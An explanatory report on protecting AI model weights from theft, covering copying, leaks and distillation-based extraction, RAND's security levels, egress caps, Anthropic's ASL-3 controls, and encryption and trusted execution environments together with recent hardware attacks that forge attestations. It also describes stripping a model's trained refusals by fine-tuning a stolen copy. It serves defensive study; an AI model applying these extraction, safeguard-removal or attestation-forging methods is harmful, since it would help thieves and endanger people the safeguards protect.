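# Protecting sensitive AI models against theft: how watermarking, access control, monitoring and encryption work together

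## What can be stolen from an AI model, and how

An AI model is a computer program that has learned its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Model theft means taking a model or its abilities without permission from its owner, the company or laboratory that trained it. A thief may copy the model directly, get a copy from someone allowed to have one, or train a new model to imitate it. Owners combine rules about who may access the model, encryption, hidden marks that identify a copy, and monitoring of customers' queries, because a defence that stops one kind of theft often does nothing against another.

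### Weights, and two kinds of access

Today's leading models are neural networks. A neural network turns its input, such as a typed question, into a list of numbers, then runs that list through many layers of multiplication and addition to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, and they are random when training starts. The training software has the network predict the next token in some text, measures the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. By the end, the billions of weights hold what the model has learned.

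*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating advanced AI, describes all of that as in effect a single computer file. Anyone who obtains the file is in much the same position as the party that trained the model, without having paid for the training. The American research organisation RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights needs only the architecture, which is the plan that sets the order of the calculations, and computing power to run the model. An expert might work out the architecture from the structure of the weights, and RAND estimated that the computing power would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, the cost of training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of answers. Newer models have long since overtaken both GPT-4 and Gemini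 Ultra, and training has become more expensive. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites a projection that single training runs will cost over $1 billion by 2027.

Most owners of such models keep the weights on servers and let customers use them only through an application programming interface, or API. The customer's software sends a question, and the server runs it through the weights and sends back only the answer. Security researchers call this black-box access. A person with white-box access has the weights themselves, and so can read every number, follow the calculation from layer to layer, and change anything. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out a scale from models no outsider can use to models anyone can download. One step in between is an API that lets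 customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples) without seeing its weights. Once the owner has published the weights for download, as with open-weight models, there is no point in guarding a particular copy.

Serving a model commercially makes it harder to protect. The weights have to be kept usable on machines that constantly answer requests from the public, which, as RAND points out, limits how far an owner can isolate them. When a model is offered through a cloud company, its security also depends on that company's machines and staff. For example, a customer who uses Anthropic's model Claude through Amazon's cloud sends the request to Amazon. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) lists preventing model theft among unsolved technical problems and notes that giving many people access to an AI system may conflict with keeping it secure.

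### Three routes

The most direct way to steal a model is to copy the file that contains its weights. An outsider might steal an employee's login or exploit a software flaw, then move from machine to machine until they find the weights. An employee or contractor may already have the necessary login. Either way, the thief gets an exact copy, which gives them full white-box access. The owner still has the original, so nothing is missing afterwards. However, the weights of the largest models run to terabytes, and a transfer that large is easier to notice than the theft of a few documents.

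A leak starts with a copy that left the owner's systems with permission. Owners give weights to research partners, hosting companies, or customers who want to run a model on their own machines, and one of these recipients, or someone on their staff, passes the file on. Whoever receives it has a copy identical to one taken by breaking into the owner's systems. The owner's network defences do not protect copies held elsewhere, and a contract with the original recipient does not bind strangers who download the file later.

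A thief can extract a model without taking any files. The thief opens one or more accounts, sends the model questions through the API and saves each answer with its question. The thief then trains another model on these pairs until it gives similar answers. Engineers call this technique distillation. The model that supplies the answers is the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student. Distillation has many legitimate uses. Black Forest Labs, an image-generation company, distilled its own premium model into smaller versions, CNAS notes, and OpenAI offers business customers tools for distillation. Distillation becomes extraction when the teacher's owner has not agreed to it. In a more elaborate form, the teacher grades the student's attempts at hard problems, and the training software reinforces the strategies that earned good grades.

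Distillation produces a different model, with its own weights and often a different size. Its developer can target particular skills, such as programming, by choosing the questions, but distillation teaches the model only what the answers to those questions contain. It is hard to establish how much the model gains in practice. A clean experiment would train the same model twice, once with the distilled answers and once without, but outsiders have neither the starting model nor the data. CNAS infers a substantial benefit from the effort that Chinese developers have allegedly put into distilling American models, since firms in a highly competitive market would be unlikely to keep paying for something useless. That is a fair inference about whether distillation helps, but it gives little indication of how much. When the Chinese company Moonshot released its strong open-weight model Kimi K3 in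 July 2026, the newsletter Transformer, in *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, could not say how much of the model's ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' own ingenuity.

Unauthorised use of a model is less serious than obtaining a copy of it. In 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that outsiders had gained access to Claude Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model, with the help of information from a breach at the recruitment company Mercor. Such intruders can query the model until the owner cuts off their access. After that they have only the answers they saved, although they could use those to train another model to imitate it.

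### What the owner loses, and why governments care

The most obvious loss is commercial. Bengio and colleagues estimate that a leading closed model (one whose weights the owner keeps private) costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. A competitor with the stolen weights can offer the same product without having to recover that sum from customers. The competitor also saves time. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a theft could erase "potentially years" of technological advantage. That may be too high for general-purpose models, because Bengio and colleagues put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones, which a thief could download for free. The theft would therefore gain the thief months, which could still matter a good deal if, as CNAS expects, AI systems begin to speed up the development of their successors.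 The comparison with open-weight models does not apply to a specialised model trained on private data, which may have no free substitute.

Theft can also strip a model of its safeguards, which puts people other than the owner at risk. A company that serves a model through an API can train it to refuse dangerous requests, filter questions and answers, and ban customers who misuse it. The filters and bans run on the company's servers, so they don't apply to a stolen copy. The trained refusals are part of the weights, but a thief can remove them by fine-tuning the model on harmful examples. The evidence for this comes from open-weight models, whose users have the same access that a thief would have. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that researchers there built TamperBench, a tool that simulates a range of such attacks, and concluded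 that present defences do not appear strong enough to guarantee that a published model stays safe. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, called the safeguards on such models "effectively meaningless". Nobody can recall stolen copies either, so if the owner later discovers a dangerous flaw, it can repair only the model on its own servers.

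Governments treat model theft as a matter of national security as well as property. In the United States, officials in 2026 have focused largely on extraction. A White House memorandum of April 2026, quoted by CNAS, described "industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities, mostly in China, to distil American models. A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously passed a bill against such campaigns. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has called the practice "stealing", according to Transformer. This is a broad use of the word, because a developer who distils a model copies its answers but not its weights.

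### The public record

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Since then, and at least into the summer of 2026, no owner or government appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights.

The finding can seem at odds with RAND's 2024 statement that at least one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked and could not be recalled. RAND was referring to LLaMA, a language model from Facebook's parent company Meta, and arguably also to a model from the French company Mistral. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta had made LLaMA available to approved researchers and government organisations. In early March 2023 someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread by torrent, which shares files directly between users' computers and so leaves no central server to shut down.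 A Meta spokesperson told CyberScoop that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process".

Neither Meta nor its critics described a break-in, and the critics complained that none had been necessary. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal put the word "leak" in quotation marks and argued in their U.S. Senate letter that Meta should have known the model would spread. Hawley's office said in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023) that Meta's vetting appeared to have been minimal and that the full model was online within days. LLaMA therefore belongs with the leaks. Bengio and colleagues list theft and leakage as separate ways for closed weights to get out, so their count of zero thefts does not contradict RAND.

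A case from June 2026 is closer to theft in the ordinary sense. The extortion group FulcrumSec announced that it had spent over two months inside the networks of the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. Information Age's *Ozempic-maker Novo Nordisk hit with $US25m ransom* reports that the group claimed to have taken 33 trained models and 75 datasets from the company's accounts on Hugging Face, a platform for storing and sharing models. These made up 1.06 of the 1.3 terabytes it claimed to have taken in total. The group demanded $25 million and said it had released three of the models as samples. According to Clinical Research News' *Novo Nordisk Clinical Trial Data Targeted in Data Attack* (2026), a second group demanded $50 million over what it described as a different intrusion, whose haul included 16.7 gigabytes of trained weights.

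Novo Nordisk confirmed unauthorised access to "a limited number of internal IT systems", but had neither confirmed nor denied the theft of its models when Security Affairs published *FulcrumSec Targets Novo Nordisk, Leaks Clinical and Research Data*. Extortionists have an incentive to exaggerate, though others can check any samples they publish. If the claim is true, intruders have already stolen model weights from a large company, though the weights belonged to specialised tools for chemistry and cell imaging rather than a frontier model.

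The short public record of thefts is also limited evidence of safety. Copying leaves the original in place, so an owner may not notice a theft, and an owner who does may not disclose it. In early 2023 a hacker broke into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed the company's technology. OpenAI told its employees and board but not the public, on the grounds that no customer or partner data had been stolen, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*. The hacker is not thought to have obtained algorithms or training data either. The public learned of the incident only through later press reports, and a theft of weights could go undisclosed in the same way.

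### Four families of measures

The defences act at different times. Access control works before and during an attempted theft by restricting who can reach the weights and how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Encryption and protected hardware must be in place beforehand, but they take effect when someone copies the file, because the copy is unreadable without the key. To counter extraction while it is happening, the owner can watch for suspicious patterns of questions, limit how many a customer may ask, or alter the answers so that they make poorer training material. Watermarks and fingerprints help only after the theft, when the owner finds a suspect model and wants to show where it came from.

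## The case for keeping the weights from leaving: access control and egress limits

Nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model. A lawsuit or a watermark in the weights may help the owner later, but neither takes the model out of circulation. For a model that could do serious harm in the wrong hands, the priority is therefore to prevent copying.

RAND focuses on the weights rather than the architecture or training data partly because the weights are easier to guard. Many engineers have to know a model's architecture, and any of them could leak it from memory, while much of the training data comes from public sources. Hardly anyone needs to read the weights, because most staff, like customers, need only the model's outputs.

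### Attackers and security levels

For its 2024 study, RAND interviewed more than 30 people from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to get at a model's weights, in nine categories. Four categories cover ordinary computer security: running unauthorised code, stealing passwords and other credentials, breaking the access control system, and bypassing it. The other five cover AI-specific attacks, eavesdropping and similar ways into closed networks, physical break-ins, tampering with suppliers, and recruiting or threatening staff. Attackers have used most of these methods against other targets, and some are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer.

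Strength in one category of security does not make up for weakness in another. In 2023 Microsoft exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, including backups of employees' computers, because a cloud storage token gave access to more than the company intended. Good encryption and armed guards do not protect against that kind of mistake.

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their money, skill and time, and defines a security level to match each class. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

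| Level | Attackers it should stop | Their resources for one operation | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Encrypted weights, a log of who opens them, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers after easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, hardware security keys, outside security reviews |
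| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee's own access | Few storage sites, restricted ways of using the weights, approval by two people, an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Physically separate storage, output caps built into hardware, protected processors |
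| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Storage on a fully isolated network, armed guards, nobody alone with the system |

The first two levels consist largely of good standard practice, applied everywhere. From SL3 the owner has to assume that the attacker already has some unexpected access, perhaps as an employee or through a software flaw that nobody else knows about. RAND therefore asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely, and for four layers at SL4 and eight at SL5. At SL4 the owner also stops trusting software at the most critical points, because an intruder who controls a server can change a software limit on transfer speed but cannot make a slow cable carry more data.

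All of this rests on expert judgement. For example, the interviewees estimated the chance that one bribery attempt would help an attacker get closer to the weights of an average technology company at no more than 20% for an amateur, 60 to 80% for a capable criminal group and over 80% for the strongest states. These figures are rough averages of opinion, and RAND offers the levels as a starting point rather than a standard. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. Their views on the higher levels ranged from the belief that SL3 would stop everyone to the belief that no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

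### Fewer copies and fewer people

Ordinary work creates many copies of a model, because researchers make working copies, training software saves intermediate versions, and systems are backed up. From SL2, the owner keeps the weights off laptops and searches its network for stray copies. From SL3, it keeps them in a few centrally managed places, and making another full copy requires approval from several people, including a senior executive. RAND also suggests leaving a fake copy on a poorly protected server that no employee has access to, so that anyone who opens it sets off an alarm. Many experts think such decoys are ineffective.

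The next step is to give each person only the access their job requires, which security engineers call least privilege. At SL3, RAND would let up to 100 people run their own code on the weights with a cap on the output, up to 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 make copies. Some of RAND's interviewees insisted that the weights could not be safe unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

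Restricted access is hard to design because even a program that returns one weight per request lets a thief copy the whole model by running it billions of times. RAND would therefore give most users an interface that accepts text and returns only the model's output. Researchers who fine-tune the model would get an interface that passes numbers in and out at its first and last layers, without showing the weights in between. This would slow some research, because much of the software that engineers use to debug models or study how they work reads the weights in full, which RAND's rules would allow only on an isolated network.

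Two-party authorisation protects against a single stolen login or a single dishonest employee. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a system in which an employee who needs the weights logs in with a physical security key, gives a reason, and waits for a second person to approve the request. The permission is temporary. RAND applies a similar rule to changes in the software that protects the weights, because an intruder who can rewrite that software doesn't need to request access. An attacker might still take over two employees' computers, propose a change from one and approve it from the other overnight, so RAND adds a delay of at least 24 hours at SL4 to give other staff time to notice and block the change.

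An allowlist lets a computer run only the programs named on it. Anthropic put allowlists on employees' devices, where they help block less sophisticated malicious software. They are weaker against an attacker who gets harmful code into an approved program. In December 2022, attackers replaced one component of a pre-release version of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building neural networks, and the replacement extracted sensitive data from infected machines. RAND doubts that popular machine-learning tools would pass the strict review it calls for at SL4, because each depends on so many other pieces of software.

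Insider-threat measures deal with people who pass all these checks. RAND's programme for SL3 includes background checks for all employees, new screening every six months for those with access to the weights, and training in how to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US Department of Defense study of employees convicted of taking data, which found that in almost 40% of cases other people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. This supports asking staff to report concerns, but it also suggests that in most cases nobody noticed a warning sign.

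Recruiters can make detection even harder by lying about who they are. A foreign agency can pose as a campaign for openness to approach an employee who thinks the company is too secretive, or as opponents of AI to approach one who thinks progress is too fast. For staff with direct access at SL4, RAND recommends vetting comparable to the US programme for people who work with nuclear weapons.

### A cap on how fast data can leave

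An egress limit is useful when the other controls have failed. An intruder who can read the weights still cannot copy them out quickly, because the limit keeps the outbound connection slow.

Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. If the owner caps outgoing traffic at 10 megabits (10 million bits) per second, sending the weights out takes 800,000 seconds, or about 9 days. At 1 megabit per second, it takes about 93 days. A thief can shorten both times by compressing the weights first. Many models store each weight in 16 bits, and RAND notes that models still perform decently with 4. A 4-bit copy is a quarter of the size, so sending it takes a little over 2 days at the faster rate and 23 days at the slower one.

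RAND advises owners to be more pessimistic and assume that the valuable portion is at most a tenth of the file, because a thief might find part of a model useful or discover a better compression method. RAND's example limits are also far stricter than 1 megabit per second. The table applies them to the same one-terabyte model.

| Cap on outgoing data | Full terabyte | A quarter | A tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
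| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 2.3 days | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days | 9 days |
| 5% of the full file per year (RAND's example for SL4) | 20 years | 5 years | 2 years |
| 400 kilobytes per hour (RAND's example for one server at SL3) | 285 years | 71 years | 29 years |

The right cap depends on how long an intruder can stay unnoticed. One extortion group claimed to have taken 1.06 terabytes of models and datasets from Novo Nordisk and to have spent over two months in the company's networks. A cap of 10 megabits per second would have let that much data out in 10 days. At 1 megabit per second it would have taken 98 days, probably longer than the group had. The most skilled groups mostly go undiscovered for years, according to RAND, so only the stricter limits in the table would delay them long enough.

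RAND estimates that a researcher takes in no more than about 100 bits per second, so a limit of 400 kilobytes per hour still allows roughly nine times what one person can read. As a more flexible alternative, RAND suggests giving each approved researcher 1 gigabyte of output a month, with perhaps 50 such accounts. Security would then depend on the cap for all accounts together. One dishonest researcher would need 83 years to remove a terabyte, but an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need only 20 months, or 5 months for a 4-bit copy. The accounts could together release 600 gigabytes a year, far more than the 1% of the weights that RAND gives elsewhere as an example of a safe annual total.

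A company also has to move its own weights, for instance to a new data centre, and a thief could try to misuse the exception it makes for such transfers. This is one reason RAND wants several people to approve each full copy. Some of RAND's interviewees called egress limits extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

### Know-how is harder to confine

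Egress limits work because the weights are large, so they do less to protect the methods a company uses to build its models, which can take up very little data. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends RAND's framework to these "algorithmic insights", meaning new techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. Such insights are very valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months because of improved methods.

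The 2026 study lists 44 attack vectors, six of them new, and defines five insight security levels against the same five classes of attacker. The new vectors include looking over someone's shoulder and drawing an employee into conversation. A few sentences can give away a valuable technique, and a cap on network traffic will not prevent that. In a 2016 experiment at 46 companies, hired testers obtained sensitive information in 91% of their attempts just by looking at screens and workspaces.

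The main defence is to limit each person to the knowledge they need. At the lower levels, the company does little more than keep sensitive research within the relevant team. At the highest, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive groups, the company restricts researchers' travel, and some staff may have to live on site. Dividing knowledge this way is a serious drawback in a field where researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas.

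Stolen weights give a thief a working model at once. Stolen insights take computing power and staff to use, but they can improve many future models, so a company that guards its weights perfectly could still lose its lead if its insights leak.

### What Anthropic put in place

Anthropic and OpenAI both published policies in 2023 that tie a model's safeguards to how dangerous its abilities are. RAND observed in 2024 that such policies did not yet contain concrete security plans. Anthropic gave more detail in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard as a precaution. It had not established that the model needed this much protection, but it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

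Anthropic reported more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Many, such as two-party authorisation and allowlists, followed the practice of other security-conscious organisations. The company considered its egress limits more unusual and described them as preliminary. It hoped to lower them over time until a thief who had broken into much of the rest of the system would still find it very hard to remove the weights before being caught. Setting the limits had already forced the company to work out what data was leaving its systems and why, which also made suspicious transfers easier to spot. Anthropic said it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection.

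Anthropic had 5.2% of its employees working on security or closely related tasks. RAND's benchmark for SL3 is 5% of staff or two dozen people, whichever is larger. Anthropic also required partners that host its models to adopt equivalent controls. Its stated next steps included reducing the exceptions to its controls and the ways of bypassing them, so some of the 100 controls did not yet apply everywhere.

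### No watermarks on the lists

RAND's 2024 list of measures ranges from screen locks to armed guards but does not include watermarking the model at any of its five levels. RAND's more recent *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), which sets out controls for each stage of an AI system's life, does not include watermarks either. Its table of controls for model weights covers encryption, role-based access, isolated storage, backups and building security.

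We can infer little from this omission about whether watermarks work, because RAND's 2024 study dealt with stopping theft and explicitly excluded what an owner should do after a model is stolen, which is when a watermark would help. But because of the omission, a company could adopt every measure up to SL5 and still be unable to show that a model on someone else's server was its own.

RAND does recommend marking documents. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include watermarked documents from their third level onward. At the fourth they add canary traps, in which the owner plants false details so that a leak can be traced to its source. Documents must circulate among staff to be useful, so the owner expects that one may leak and plans to find out who leaked it. The same reasoning applies to weights that an owner gives to partners or customers.

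### Insiders, states and customers

The ASL-3 standard covered only basic insiders, which Anthropic defined as employees without access to the systems that process the weights. Anyone who had such access, or could request it, counted as a sophisticated insider and fell outside the standard. These employees still needed a second person's approval, but Anthropic did not claim that its protections would stop them. RAND's SL3 is more ambitious because it is meant to stop insiders including senior members of the research team. A company can therefore meet ASL-3 without reaching SL3, despite the similar names.

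Anthropic also excluded states that target the company specifically. It reasoned that the model would add little to the harm such states could already do, and it expected further testing to confirm this. That may be right about weapons, but it does not account for the commercial and strategic value of a leading model, which would be reason enough for a state to steal one.

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. It thought reaching SL5 would take new hardware and probably help from national security agencies. RAND also mostly assumed a foreign attacker working in secret. A company would have a much harder task if its own government were prepared to use state powers against it.

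Customers pose a different problem, because the owner is paid to send them the model's answers. RAND's example cap for SL4 would let a one-terabyte model send out 50 gigabytes a year. At about four bytes per token, that is some 12 billion tokens, or 34 tokens a day for each of a million customers. A popular service would need either many installations, each with its own copy of the weights to guard, or a much looser cap. Even a strict cap would not prevent extraction, because a thief can train a student model using only the text of the answers. RAND counts this among its 38 attack vectors, and at SL3 it asks owners to detect and block queries that look like distillation attempts.

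## The case for making a copy useless: encryption and protected hardware

If an owner encrypts a model's weights, a thief who steals the file cannot use it without also getting the key. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key, a secret number, can restore it. A typical key is 32 bytes long, and nobody has enough computing power to find it by guessing. The owner then has to guard 32 bytes instead of a terabyte, which is easier in that a single well-protected machine can hold the key. However, a cap on outgoing data does almost nothing to protect a secret this small. Even under RAND's example limit of 400 kilobytes per hour, a thief could send the key out in under a third of a second.

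### Storage, transit and use

Encryption in storage protects the file on a disk or in a backup. Encryption in transit protects it as it moves between machines or data centres, so that someone who taps the line records only scrambled data. Both are routine, and RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends them for the weights of deployed models, along with encryption built into the storage hardware.

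Encrypting the weights while they are in use is much harder. To answer a question, the processor has to multiply the input by the weights, and if the weights are scrambled with ordinary encryption, the result is meaningless. The server must therefore decrypt the weights into its memory, where those of a popular model stay day and night. An intruder who takes over the operating system can read them. So can a cloud company, through its hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into virtual machines for different customers.

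A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is meant to close this gap. The processor sets aside part of the memory, blocks other software from it, and encrypts whatever it writes there. The data becomes readable again only inside the chip. Intel sells this technology as SGX and TDX, and AMD as SEV-SNP. The industry calls this approach confidential computing. Most AI calculations run on graphics processors (GPUs) rather than on a server's main processor. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nvidia extended the protection to GPUs with its Hopper generation of chips.

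### Loading a model into a TEE

Suppose a laboratory wants to run its model in a cloud company's data centre. It encrypts the weights, uploads the file, and keeps the key on its own key server. The cloud company starts a virtual machine inside a TEE to run the laboratory's program for answering questions. As the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a measurement, which is a short digest of the software. Changing even one character of the measured code changes the measurement.

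The program next asks the processor for an attestation report, which contains the measurement and the version of the chip's security software. The program adds a newly generated public key to the report, which anyone can use to encrypt messages that only the program can decrypt. The processor then signs the report with a key derived from a secret inside the chip. The chip maker vouches for the signing key through a chain of certificates (Sakurai, *TEE Anchor*, 2026), so a distant computer can confirm that the report came from a genuine chip.

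The laboratory's key server checks the signature and the certificates, and compares the measurement with a list of programs that the laboratory has approved. The GPU must also be checked. In one arrangement that Intel offers, its own service verifies the processor's report and forwards the GPU's evidence to a service run by Nvidia. If any check fails, the key server sends nothing, and the cloud company has only an encrypted file. Otherwise, the server encrypts the key to the weights with the program's public key and sends it over the cloud company's network, where nobody at the company can read it.

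The program can now decrypt the weights inside the TEE. To move them to the GPU, it encrypts them again and sends them through a shared area of memory that NVIDIA calls a bounce buffer. The GPU decrypts them, and the model then runs as usual. Customers' questions and the model's answers are also encrypted as they travel between the customer and the TEE.

### Whom the owner still has to trust

If everything works, the laboratory no longer has to trust the cloud company or its administrators with the weights, and an intruder who takes over the host's operating system gets nothing useful. *AI Security Priorities* points out that an owner could then let customers run a closed model on their own servers without giving up control of the weights. For example, a bank that cannot send its data outside could host the model itself without having a readable copy to leak.

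The owner must still trust the chip maker, which knows the signing key or the secret from which the key derives. A dishonest or hacked chip maker could therefore vouch for a chip that protects nothing. The owner must also trust the program inside the TEE. Attestation establishes which program is running, but a program with the right measurement can still have a flaw that lets a customer read its memory. Finally, an employee of the owner who can add programs to the key server's approved list could add one that writes the weights to a disk, so changes to that list, like access to the weights, need a second person's approval.

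Anyone allowed to query a model in a trusted execution environment (TEE) can still try to extract it, because the TEE has to send out the model's answers. Encryption that hides customers' questions from the cloud company can also hide them from the owner's monitors. A TEE also doesn't protect weights that have already left it in readable form, although some researchers have built models whose layers need a secret key to work properly.

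### The cost in speed

A TEE slows a GPU mainly when data moves between the GPU and the main processor, because the data must be encrypted and decrypted each time. Running a language model involves few large transfers after the weights are loaded. The weights may take up hundreds of gigabytes, but they are transferred once and stay in the GPU's memory. A question of a thousand tokens is only about 4 kilobytes of text.

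Zhu, Yin and colleagues, in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* (2024), found that confidential computing slowed most typical language model queries by less than 7%, and caused almost no slowdown for larger models and longer texts. At 7%, a service that needs 100 GPUs would need about 8 more. Nvidia has since followed the H100's Hopper generation with faster chips, and the result does not carry over to training, where machines exchange far more data. *AI Security Priorities* still lists thorough performance tests across different chips and workloads among the field's needs.

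Homomorphic encryption avoids decrypting the weights at all. It encrypts numbers so that calculations on them produce the correct answer in encrypted form. In a toy example, the owner encrypts each number by multiplying it by a secret key of 7, so 3 becomes 21 and 5 becomes 35. A computer without the key can add these to get 56, and the owner divides by 7 to get 8, which is 3 plus 5. Anyone could break this scheme. Secure schemes add random noise to every encrypted number and support multiplication as well as addition. The noise grows with each calculation, so the computer has to regularly run a lengthy procedure to reduce it before it makes the answer unreadable.

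Computing on encrypted weights means the owner doesn't have to trust the chip maker or the cloud company, since the machine never holds a readable weight. However, it is typically slower by a factor of thousands or more. At a factor of 1,000, an answer that normally takes 10 seconds would take nearly 3 hours. The answer also comes out encrypted, so someone with the key has to decrypt it before the customer can read it. Owners who want to protect a large language model's weights in use therefore have to rely on TEEs for now, which makes the weaknesses of TEEs important.

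### Attacks on TEEs since 2025

Intel's first trusted execution environments (TEEs) were in personal computers and protected only a few hundred megabytes of memory. Servers need to protect a terabyte or more, and the encryption used in the early versions would have slowed them badly. The chip makers chose a lighter kind for servers, which left two weaknesses. The encryption is deterministic, so the same data written to the same place with the same key always looks the same when encrypted, and an observer can recognise repeats. The processor also cannot tell whether the memory holds the latest data or an older version.

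Several research teams have exploited these weaknesses with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the devices used in the first two attacks in the table at $50 to $1,000. The two attacks that need no physical access instead interfere with how an AMD processor sets up its protections.

| Attack | Published | Cost of equipment | Physical access | What the researchers showed |
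|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | About $1,000 | Yes | Recovered secrets from Intel SGX, including attestation keys |
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | $50 | Yes | Read and changed memory protected by Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Yes | Forged Intel attestations, passed Nvidia's check without protection, and took signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
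| Fabricked | April 2026 | None | No | Read and changed protected memory on AMD, and forged attestations |
| DDRop | September 2026 | $159 | One brief visit | Read protected memory on Intel TDX, and forged attestations |
| Mior | September 2026 | None | No | Read and changed protected memory on AMD, and forged attestations |

*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) was the first of these attacks to work on DDR5, the memory used in current servers. Earlier research had put the cost of the equipment for such an attack at around $170,000, but the researchers built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron. They also needed control of the host's operating system, which a cloud operator already has. They extracted a key from a fully patched Intel machine and could use it to sign false attestation reports on any computer. They could also present a report from another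 computer's Nvidia GPU as their own, which let them run AI programs without protection and still pass the attestation check.

Forged attestation is a greater threat to a model's owner than the exposure of one machine's memory. A key server that accepts a forged report will send the key to an unprotected machine, where the thief can use it to decrypt the whole file. Nobody has publicly demonstrated this attack against a leading laboratory. Chuang and colleagues tested blockchain services and small AI applications, but an owner's key server would depend on the same kind of report.

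DDRop is cheaper and easier to hide. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (*DDRop*, 2026) needed one short visit to install the device and did everything else through the host's software. They read the memory of another customer's virtual machine, then restored it so the victim saw no sign of tampering. They also got a virtual machine with a backdoor to pass attestation as a trusted one. An optional Intel mode with stronger memory checks would block the attack on another customer's machine but not the forged attestation. The effect on AMD's chips was more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

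Fabricked and Mior are more troubling in one respect, because SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand software attacks by a dishonest cloud company. Fabricked succeeded every time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, and AMD issued firmware updates for three generations of its chips. Five months later, XCA's *Mior* (2026) achieved the same result by a different method. An owner can at least refuse to release keys to machines that lack the latest update, but TEE.fail has no such remedy. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it could not change the memory encryption of existing chips with an update.

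### The chip makers' replies

Intel and AMD said they had never promised to stop such physical attacks. Intel said it would not list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of security flaws, and it took the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix. AMD has made at least one exception. In December 2025 it released mitigations for a different physical attack that its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* also describes as out of scope. Nvidia said that physical security, together with protections such as Intel TDX, reduced the risk to its GPUs.

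Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, reports Intel's explanation that fully protecting memory would significantly raise the cost of running a server. He also found that many companies' descriptions of TEEs contradicted the chip makers' own technical documents. Nvidia claimed protection against "anyone with physical access to the servers", and Anthropic, in a post about keeping chats confidential, credited TEEs with "protections against physical attacks". HD Moore, a security researcher, told Goodin he was surprised that Intel and AMD excluded physical access "when it's the entire point". A careful reader could have found the exclusion, but an owner who relied on the marketing would have expected much more protection.

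Until chip makers redesign the hardware, the practical answer is to check where a machine is and who controls it, which ordinary attestation does not do. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, in which an attacker could divert a connection from a legitimate server to a compromised one without the client noticing. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the diversion.

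Sakurai proposes that the organisation running a machine should sign a certificate for its processor's unique identifier. The key server would then release keys only to processors certified by a trusted organisation. A thief who extracts a signing key from a machine at home could not use it to get keys from the server, because that signing key is tied to a processor without such a certificate. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests. Intel has a similar scheme for its own chips.

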